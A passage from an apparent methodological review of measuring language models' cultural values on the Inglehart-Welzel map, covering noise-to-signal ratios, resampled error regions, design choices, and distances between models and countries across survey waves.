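| Petitions (E025) | 1 to 3 | −0.79 | ±0.21 | 1.58 |
| Homosexuality (F118) | 1 to 10 | +0.22 | ±0.05 | 1.94 |
| National pride (G006) | 1 to 4 | ±0.32 | +0.71 | 2.13 |
| Authority (E018) | 1 to 3 | ±0.32 | +0.61 | 1.21 |
| Autonomy index (Y003) | −2 to +2 | ±0.20 | +0.46 | 1.84 |
| God (F063) | 1 to 10 | ±0.08 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Abortion (F120) | 1 to 10 | ±0.08 | +0.19 | 1.70 |

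The figures marked ± are rough because they assume that each item also has the estimated average loading of 0.23 on its other axis, with an unknown sign. Loadings of that size would also reduce the main-axis shifts by 12 to 15 percent.

Trust has the smallest coefficient on the horizontal axis but causes the largest jump, because human answers to a two-option item have a small standard deviation. A model that switches from "need to be very careful" to "most people can be trusted" moves more than five times as far as one that raises its rating for homosexuality by one point. Even with averaging over ten descriptors, changing the trust answer under one of them moves the model's position by 0.12.

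Equal weights don't remove the jump. With the scoring rule in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, a one-step change in the trust answer changes the horizontal score by 0.45, while the average country is only 0.40 from the centre of that map. The study avoids such jumps by asking for percentages, which can change gradually.

The last column shows how far a model can move by going from one end of a scale to the other. Happiness can move it furthest on the horizontal axis, and national pride furthest on the vertical one. Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, single out the same two items for criticism. They doubt that happiness is a value at all, and suspect that it correlated with the other survival items in the 1990s partly because post-communist countries were unusually unhappy. They also question why national pride should belong on an axis about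 religion, when nationalism is itself a product of modernisation. A language model can only invent its answers about happiness and national pride, so two of its least meaningful answers have some of the largest effects on its position.

For dilemmas, the last column is more useful. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* scales an average probability to the item's whole range, so a change of 0.1 in that probability moves the point by a tenth of the figure in the column. With these coefficients, the point moves 0.29 map units for happiness but only 0.12 for trust, which becomes the least sensitive horizontal item.

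### The noise-to-signal ratio

The step table shows what a changed answer would do, but not how often answers change. For that, Nguyen and Ahmad propose the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR). For one model and one item it is

NSR = (s_runs + s_prompts) / s_models.

For each survey item, s_runs is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, s_prompts is the standard deviation over thirty prompts, and s_models is the standard deviation of the models' mean answers. If the ratio (s_runs + s_prompts) / s_models is above 1, the model's own variation exceeds the differences between models. For Gemma2-2B's ratings of the importance of God, the ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65.

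Three of the 120 model-item combinations have no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 have a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The median is 0.87, and the highest is 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. GPT-4o is above 1 on six of the ten items, while GPT-4o-mini, which Nguyen and Ahmad queried in the same way, is above 1 on only two.

The last column of the next table replaces the sum in the numerator with √(s_runs² + s_prompts²), the usual way to combine two independent sources of variation.

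| Item | Median NSR | Models above 1 | Models above 1 with squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.38 | 6 of 11 | 5 |
| Post-materialist index | 1.18 | 6 of 12 | 6 |
| National pride | 1.05 | 7 of 11 | 1 |
| Trust | 0.96 | 5 of 12 | 4 |
| God | 0.95 | 5 of 12 | 4 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 4 of 12 | 2 |
| Petitions | 0.81 | 6 of 12 | 6 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 3 of 11 | 2 |
| Authority | 0.42 | 4 of 12 | 4 |
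| Autonomy index | 0.00 | 3 of 12 | 3 |

### How far to trust the ratio

Adding the two standard deviations, rather than their squares, has a large effect on the headline result. With squares, the number of combinations above 1 falls from 49 to 37, and GPT-4o's count from six to three. National pride changes most, because six of its seven models above 1 were only just over the threshold or had two standard deviations of similar size.

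Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that using squares would give smaller values. They defend the sum as a conservative upper bound on noise and say this gives a ratio above 1 a strict meaning. But an upper bound is conservative only for showing that a model's answer is reliable. If the ratio stays below 1 even with the noise overestimated, the answer is safely reliable, whereas a ratio slightly above 1 may be there only because of the overestimate.

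The sum may also count random variation between runs twice. GPT-4o answered the thirty prompts at its default temperature, according to one of the study's two conflicting descriptions. If so, s_prompts already includes that variation. On its own, s_prompts exceeds the spread between models on only one item, the post-materialist index, where the reported standard deviation of 1.14 is too large for a three-point scale. The evidence that GPT-4o is unreliable on most items is therefore weak.

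The denominator depends on which models are in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio on homosexuality is 0.57, which is its own spread of 1.23 divided by the spread of 2.16 between models. If all the models in a study gave ratings between 8 and 10, the spread between them might be 0.7, and Claude's ratio would be 1.76 with the same answers. Reliability coefficients for human tests also depend on the group tested, so this isn't a mistake in itself. But the map is mostly used to compare models with countries, and countries are much closer together than models. On trust, the spread is 0.44 between these models and roughly 0.14 between countries. GPT-4o-mini's ratio on that item would rise from 0.99 to about 3 if the denominator were the spread between countries.

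Nguyen and Ahmad partly anticipate this objection, noting that the denominator comes from at most twelve models and that ratios near 1 need caution. A standard deviation estimated from twelve values typically has an error of about 20 percent, and roughly one ratio in six is within 20 percent of 1, between 0.8 and 1.2.

A model that always answers at the same end of the scale has a ratio of zero. This helps to explain the low median for homosexuality, which GPT-4o and two other models always rated at 10. A change of prompt could make such a model more tolerant without raising its answer, so the ratio would understate its sensitivity to prompts. (The study's text includes Phi3-Mini in this group, but its full table gives that model a spread of 1.51 points across prompts.) Nguyen and Ahmad accept that a low median can hide unstable models, and cite Claude's changing answers on the same item.

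Refusals can also make a model look more stable than it is. AceGPT-7B has a ratio of exactly 0 on respect for authority, but only three of its ten replies were usable in the repeated runs, and fifteen of thirty across prompts. The study leaves a ratio undefined only when fewer than two replies are usable.

The ratio describes a single answer, but a plotted point is an average. If a model's answers vary between prompts as much as the models differ from one another, one answer is weak evidence about the model. The average over thirty prompts, however, has a standard error of only 1/√30, or 18 percent, of that spread, if the prompts are a fair sample of possible wordings. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to collect more answers before considering whether to discard the item.

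Nguyen and Ahmad recommend a stricter approach, excluding items above 1 from any claim about a model's culture. This would remove a median of four items per model and leave Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, with only one. Since each model would lose different items, their positions would no longer be on the same axes. It is better to keep all ten items and let the noisy ones widen the error region. The scoring coefficients don't automatically give noisy items less weight. Authority has the smallest coefficient on its axis in the individual-level calculation, although Nguyen and Ahmad write that reliable items such as authority dominate the projection.

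Their most important reply is that the ratio tests reliability, meaning consistency over repeated measurement, and not validity, meaning whether the items measure what they are supposed to measure. A model could pass on every item and still give answers unrelated to anything the questions measure in people. They argue only that reliability has to come first, and that many answers fail even that test. They are right, and the objections to their particular threshold don't change this, since almost a third of the combinations still fail with squares.

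### Drawing an error region

Nguyen and Ahmad call a position misleading if it has no confidence region, though their own table of positions has none. A researcher can estimate this region by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the replies already collected to see how much the position would vary with other prompts and runs.

1. Write twenty descriptors that all ask for the same thing, and put each item to the model five times under each descriptor at temperature 1. This gives 1,000 replies.
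2. Draw twenty descriptors at random from the twenty, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. For each descriptor drawn, draw five replies to each item from the five collected, again with replacement.
4. Average the codes for each item and compute a point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times, and draw an ellipse that contains 95 percent of the resulting points.

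All ten items must share the same draw of descriptors, because a descriptor that makes a model more trusting may also make it more tolerant, and both changes move the point to the right. Drawing descriptors separately for each item would ignore this correlation and make the region too small. The researcher can draw the replies within a descriptor separately for each item, because they came from separate requests.

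Resampling the runs of a single prompt isn't enough. As an illustration, take the two spreads that Nguyen and Ahmad report for Gemma2-2B on trust, 0.48 between runs and 0.35 between prompts. In map units these are 0.56 and 0.41, and the standard error of the item's contribution to x is

√(0.41² / P + 0.56² / (P × R)),

for P prompts with R runs each. A hundred requests give the following results.

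| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error on x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 |

With one prompt, more runs can't reduce the error below 0.41. A region based only on variation between seeds would show an error of about 0.06 and miss nearly all of the uncertainty. At temperature 0, repeated runs are normally identical, so the researcher can resample only prompts.

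Resampling only a few descriptors gives an error region that is too narrow. If the points are roughly normally distributed, the ellipse is about a quarter too narrow with ten descriptors and about an eighth too narrow with twenty. Resampling the runs as well widens it slightly, because each descriptor's average already includes some random variation.

Two models can differ reliably even if their regions overlap. To compare them, the researcher uses the same descriptors for both models in each draw, subtracts one model's point from the other's, and plots the region for the differences. If that region excludes zero, the models differ under prompts of this kind.

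The region reflects only the variation the researcher resampled. Choices that stay the same in every draw, such as English prompts or a neutral tone, don't widen it, however much they move the plotted point. Resampling two tones would give a meaningless figure, because they aren't a random sample of all possible tones. Researchers need to compare the options for these choices separately.

### Crossing the choices

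A small design can compare four choices, with two versions of each.

| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 | New replies needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Neutral | Combative | Yes |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Refusals | Average the answers given | Fill each gap with the human mean | No |
| Scoring | Coefficients from an individual-level fit | Equal weights | No |

Using every combination of the choices gives sixteen points. Only tone and temperature require new replies. With two tones, twenty descriptors, one run at temperature 0 and five at temperature 1, the model answers each item 240 times, or 2,400 times across the ten items. The researcher then scores the same replies four ways to cover the remaining choices.

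*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* describes a survey-weighted version of the individual-level fit. Equal-weight scores are in different units, so the researcher first has to convert them by regressing the published country coordinates on the countries' equal-weight scores. Pairing country-level coefficients with the published constants is an error rather than a reasonable alternative, so it doesn't belong in the design.

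The treatment of refusals matters even when a model usually answers. Suppose it rates homosexuality at 10 in 70 percent of runs and refuses in the rest. The average of its answers is 10, but filling in the refusals lowers it to 8.07, which moves the model's point 0.4 map units towards survival values. If the model never answers an item, averaging leaves those cells of the design empty, and the researcher should report them as empty.

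Filling gaps with the middle of each scale can shift a model's position on the map. Inglehart and Welzel used the midpoint of every scale as a naive prediction for 65 societies. This put the predicted position in the upper half of the map, and only seven societies were within one standard deviation of it. With the coefficients used here, a model that answered every item at the midpoint would be at (0.87, 1.76), well towards the secular end. Filling in national pride alone with 2.5 instead of the human mean of 1.55 raises the point by 0.67.

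The researcher first looks at how much each choice matters within each version of the other choices, because an average effect can mislead. Suppose the probability that a model answers "most people can be trusted" is 0.4 under the neutral tone and 0.7 under the combative one, and its other answers never change. Its horizontal coordinates are as follows.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
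| Neutral | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| Combative | 3.17 | 2.82 |

Raising the temperature moves the point 0.47 to the right under the neutral tone and 0.35 to the left under the combative one. These shifts nearly cancel, so the average effect is only 0.06. The combative tone changes the model's most probable answer, and temperature 0 exaggerates such a change. A researcher who tested tone only at temperature 0 would overstate its effect on the model's average answer by a factor of more than three.

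Next, the researcher compares each difference with its error region, using the same draws for both versions. If the region includes zero, the researcher can't conclude that the choice matters, though the experiment may be too small to detect a modest effect. The region is often narrow for a difference between two scoring rules, because both rules score the same replies and so share most of their random variation.

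How to handle a large difference depends on which choice causes it. If tone moves the point, the researcher can average over tones or limit the claim to one of them. If temperature has a large effect, the model's most likely answer differs from its mean answer, and the researcher has to decide which one the study is about. If the scoring rule moves the point, collecting more replies won't remove the difference, so the researcher should show both positions. Averaging all sixteen points would hide which choices caused the differences.

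### What a report of a model point should state

Published studies often omit details that readers need to check or repeat the calculation. For example, neither Tao and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad print their loadings. Nguyen and Ahmad do report when they queried the models, 6 May 2026 for the commercial ones and 7 July for the open ones, which is useful because providers can update a hosted model without notice.

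A report of a model point should state:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the queries
- the full text of every prompt, including its language, the order of the options and whose answer it asks for
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the provider's interface actually applied them
- the number of prompts, the number of runs of each, and the number of usable and unusable replies for each item
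- the rule for turning replies into codes and the treatment of refusals
- each item's mean code, with its spread between runs and between prompts given separately
- the survey data behind the axes, including the waves, the survey weights and whether the fit used individuals or national averages
- the human means and standard deviations, the scoring coefficients and the rescaling constants
- the coordinates with an error region, and what the researcher resampled to draw it
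- the position under at least one other tone, temperature, treatment of refusals and scoring rule
- where readers can download the raw replies and the coded answers

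## Comparing the point with countries

With the model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂), the Euclidean distance between them is the length of the straight line that joins them:

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²].

The country with the smallest d is the model's nearest neighbour. Claims that a model resembles a particular culture usually depend on this number, but it is less informative than it appears.

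### What the distance assumes

The distance formula treats one unit on the horizontal axis as equal to one unit on the vertical axis, although there is no empirical reason to do so. The rescaling constants can change which country is nearest, so it is worth also computing the distances from the unrescaled scores.

The formula also treats a country as a single point, its mean. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, which rescaling turns into 1.81 map units horizontally and 1.61 vertically. The added constants, 0.38 and −0.01, don't affect the spread. GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland is about a ninth of the horizontal standard deviation.

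The spread within one country is somewhat smaller, because part of the variation is between countries. If Finns' scores roughly followed a bell curve on each axis, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.4, only about 1 percent of Finns would be within 0.20 units of Finland's point. GPT-4o would then be closer to the Finnish average than almost any Finn, so a distance this small doesn't mean the model answers like a typical Finn.

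The spread also limits the precision of the country's point. With 1,000 respondents, the mean has a standard error of about 1.5/√1,000, or 0.05 units, on the horizontal axis. GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra differ by only 0.01, so samples of this size can't show which country is nearer, even before accounting for the model's error region.

Finally, different sets of ten answers can produce the same point, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. For example, two models might give the same answers on eight items but differ on trust and homosexuality. One answers that most people can be trusted and rates homosexuality at 4, while the other answers that people should be treated with caution and rates it at 9. With the coefficients from the worked example, the difference on trust shifts the point by 1.17 units and the difference on homosexuality shifts it by 1.08 in the opposite direction,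 so the two points are only about 0.1 units apart. The disagreement is visible in the distance over all ten z-scores, which is 2.7 standard deviations.

Some researchers compare models with regions instead of countries. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* averages the positions of the countries in each of eight cultural regions and assigns each point to the nearest average. This makes the result depend less on any one country, but the region labels can mislead. When five open models answered as people in 234 occupations, auditors and insurance underwriters were often nearest to the Confucian region. The models had given these occupations more secular and less self-expressive answers than most others, a pattern that has little to do with Confucian culture.

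### OpenAI's models from 2020 to 2024

Tao and colleagues measured the distances between 107 countries and five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. They then tested cultural prompting, which names a country in the descriptor. These models are now old, but later studies still use the results as a reference.

| Model | Nearest country | Distance from Jordan | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
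|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | – | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | 5.14 | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | 4.19 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | 4.34 | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | 4.10 | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Jordan was the farthest country from all four models whose distances appear in the table. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but their vertical positions varied without a trend over time. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. This description is hard to reconcile with the distances, because the Netherlands is among the three nearest countries for both.

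The mean distances without a named country reflect how spread out the countries are, as well as any bias in the model. A single point can't be close to all 107 countries, so even a model at the centre of the map would have a substantial mean distance. Cultural prompting replaces that point with 107 points, each of which can move towards its own country.

For GPT-4o, the remaining mean distance of 1.57 is about as large as the distance between its default point and Uruguay. Results also varied widely between countries. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, Andorra's from 0.21 to 2.26 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94. Finland and Andorra were already so close to the default point that their distances could hardly fall, so the 71 percent partly depends on where the default point was.

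Whole-number answers may explain part of the remaining error. A model answering as an average Dutch person should choose "most people can be trusted", as two thirds of Dutch respondents did in the sixth WVS wave. That answer is coded 1, while the Dutch average is 1.33, and the difference would put the model's point 0.39 map units too far to the right. Similar errors on other items could add up to a large distance even if the model gave the most common answer to every question.

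A smaller distance also doesn't show that the model moved in the right direction. Rajesh tested eight models on eight countries and found that distance and direction didn't always improve together. A model can overshoot a country on one axis and still end up closer to it overall.

### Which 2026 results share a scale

Many newer studies report coordinates, but only some use the same units as Tao and colleagues.

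| Study | How it computes positions | Comparable with Tao and colleagues' coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* | Individual-level fit with the published constants | Yes |
| *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* | Individual-level fit with the published constants | Yes |
| Greco and colleagues | Individual-level fit with the published constants | Yes |
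| Nguyen and Ahmad | Fit to national averages with the published constants | No |
| *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* | Equal weights, no constants | No |
| *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* | Probabilities from dilemmas, rescaled to the survey items' ranges | No |

*GYROval* avoids the problem by not placing models on a country map. Its coordinates are shares of responses rather than the factor scores used to place countries.

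Of the comparable studies, *Prompt Programming* reports distances most fully. It placed Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS in a fairly tight cluster towards the self-expression end. With no country named, their mean distances ran from 2.22 for Llama 3.3 to 3.15 for the larger GPT-OSS, similar to those of the older OpenAI models. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced the distances to between 0.97 and 2.01. Greco and colleagues also found the smaller GPT-OSS in the upper right of the map when they gave it no persona.

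*Prompt Programming* also used software that repeatedly rewrites the country instruction to reduce the distances. It optimised each prompt on 80 percent of the countries and tested it on the rest. The best version lowered Llama 4's mean distance from 2.01 to 0.82, but raised Llama 3.3's from 0.97 to 1.35. Testing on other countries guards against a prompt that works only for the countries used to write it. A prompt could still reach the right point with the wrong answers, because the software optimises only the final distance.

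Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates are best compared with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at (1.28, 0.39), scored much lower on self-expression than GPT-4o, at (3.66, 0.18). Yi-6B, at (3.28, 0.53), was close to GPT-4o. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place averaged (2.97, 0.59).

### Four models and forty countries

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* has the most detailed results for models from 2026. It compared Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with 40 countries, using WVS waves 4 to 7 (about 1999 to 2023). Fourteen countries had data from all four waves, and the other 26 had data from three. The models estimated the distribution of answers in a population. The prompt named no country, only a country, or a country and a survey year.

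Distances in the table are from each country's latest surveyed position. A positive bias means the model placed countries too far towards self-expression values on the horizontal axis, or too far towards secular-rational values on the vertical axis.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Horizontal bias | Vertical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 0.000 | −0.047 |
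| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | +0.043 | −0.049 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | +0.085 | −0.046 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | +0.118 | +0.067 |

Countries are on average 0.40 from the centre of this map, so a model that placed its unnamed population exactly at the centre would still have a mean distance of 0.40. The four models' mean distances exceed this by about 0.09 to 0.22, and only that excess suggests a lean in their defaults.

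Naming the country reduced the mean distance by 61 to 71 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' study. Percentages allow a comparison even though the two studies measure distance in different units, but the larger reduction doesn't show that newer models contain more information about countries. The studies used different countries, and a distribution of answers can match a national average of 1.33 on trust, which a single answer can't.

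Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Some models placed countries too close together. Claude's spread on the vertical axis was 65 percent of the actual spread, and Qwen's spread on the horizontal axis was 77 percent.

### A lag of several years

When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers often matched an older survey wave better than the latest one. For each of the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, the researchers found the wave closest to the model's point and counted the years from that wave to the latest.

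| Model | Mean lag in years (95% interval) | Mean lag in waves | Countries where the latest wave fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 0.89 | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0.69 | about 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0.67 | about 57% |

These figures probably overstate how outdated the models are. The closest wave can't be newer than the latest one, so any error in placing a country can only lengthen the lag. Picking one of each country's waves at random would give a mean lag of about 1.2 waves and select the latest wave 30 percent of the time. Claude's results are only slightly better. The average distances are more reassuring because, for every model, they were smallest for the latest wave and grew as the waves got older.

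The direction of the errors gives mixed support for a lag. Most countries moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values over these two decades, so a model with an outdated picture should place them too close to the traditional and survival ends. Three models did place countries too close to the traditional end. But three also placed them too far towards self-expression, so another bias must outweigh any lag on that axis.

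Stating the year of the latest survey made little difference. Claude's mean distance was 0.177 without the year and 0.182 with it, and the other models' distances changed just as little. The researchers also named the year of each earlier survey to see whether the models could reproduce a country's path across the map. The models mostly moved countries in the right general direction, but for the ten countries with a clear path they covered only 45 to 68 percent of the real distance, depending on the model. For four countries that had barely moved in the surveys, the models showed more movement than the surveys did.

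General direction is easy to get right when most countries move the same way, so the researchers also tested timing. They shuffled each model's steps between survey periods and checked whether the match with the real steps got worse. It got worse for Gemini in every version of the test and for Qwen in none, while the results for Claude and GPT-5.5 depended on which countries were included. The models found it even harder to reproduce reversals, which occurred in six countries, including Japan and Jordan, where values had turned back sharply at some point. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement around it.

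### How the survey wave can change the nearest country

Countries move on the map over time, so which country is nearest to a model depends on which survey the researcher uses. Of the 40 countries, 36 moved at least 0.13 units per decade on the equal-weight map. Along the horizontal axis, 0.13 units is equivalent to roughly 0.4 units on Tao and colleagues' map, twice GPT-4o's distance from Finland.

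No published study seems to report a model's nearest country separately for each wave, but the choice of wave can change the result. In an invented example, a model is at (2.0, 1.0). Between 2006 and 2018, country A moves from (1.8, 0.9) to (2.4, 1.3), and country B moves from (1.5, 0.7) to (1.9, 0.8), so the model's nearest country changes from A to B.

| Survey data | Distance from A | Distance from B | Nearest |
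|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.22 | 0.58 | A |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.22 | B |
| Average of both | 0.14 | 0.39 | A |

Averaging the surveys, as Tao and colleagues do, makes A look closer to the model than it was in either year and hides that B is now nearer. To say which country a model resembles today, a researcher should use each country's latest survey and list all the countries that are roughly tied for nearest.

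### Training data or the instrument

Tao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the models lean towards self-expression: English prompts, training text that over-represents some cultures, and the values of a development team based in the United States. They also suspect that training GPT-3.5-turbo on people's ratings of its answers made it more secular, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about the training for them to test this.

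Later work sometimes presents the training-data explanation as fact. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) states that models absorb cultural assumptions from mostly English internet text. It also describes all five models that Tao and colleagues tested as squarely secular and self-expressive, although GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average on the vertical axis.

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western position less to training text than to the survey instrument, which consists of ten questions in English with the answers reduced to two dimensions. They argue that if training text determined the position, models trained for other populations should move towards those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models they tested were developed in China and trained heavily on Chinese text, but all were on the self-expression side. AceGPT's answers also showed no move towards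 Arab countries, though too many were missing for this to be strong evidence.

The Qwen result is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out training data as an explanation. A model trained heavily on Chinese may also have learned from a lot of English text, and without the proportions nobody can predict where its training would place it on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad also didn't vary the instrument in ways that would test their explanation, such as asking in Chinese or using a different questionnaire.

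Other studies have varied the prompt language and the questionnaire. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models' answers resembled Western ones even when the questions weren't in English, so English prompts alone are an unlikely explanation for the resemblance. It also cites a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to a different values questionnaire, the VSM 2013, matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. On the ten map items, GPT-4 was nearest to Australia, so the choice of questionnaire can evidently change which country a model resembles.

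However, a related bias also appears when models give advice instead of answering the ten survey items. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries and compared 840 replies with WVS data. Overall, all three models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice more collectivist than the survey answers. Individualism isn't the same as self-expression, but this bias can't come from a forced choice between survey options, because the models gave open-ended advice.

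The results in *Accurate in space* suggest that both explanations contribute. Asking for percentages removes the jumps that whole-number answers cause, and naming a country removes the doubt about whose answers the model should give. With both changes, three of the four models still leaned towards self-expression, but only by 0.04 to 0.12 units, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 of Tao and colleagues' map units. This remaining lean is hard to attribute to the format and probably comes from training. The instrument probably contributes a good deal to the much larger distances in other studies and to which country a model lands beside.

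The quantity of training text can't be the whole explanation either. The largest errors in *Accurate in space* were mostly for East and Southeast Asian countries, whose main languages are well represented online. A more direct test would give the same model the ten items before and after training on human feedback, asking each time for both single answers and percentages. A shift in both formats would suggest that the feedback was responsible, and a gap between the formats at either stage would suggest an effect of how the questions were asked.
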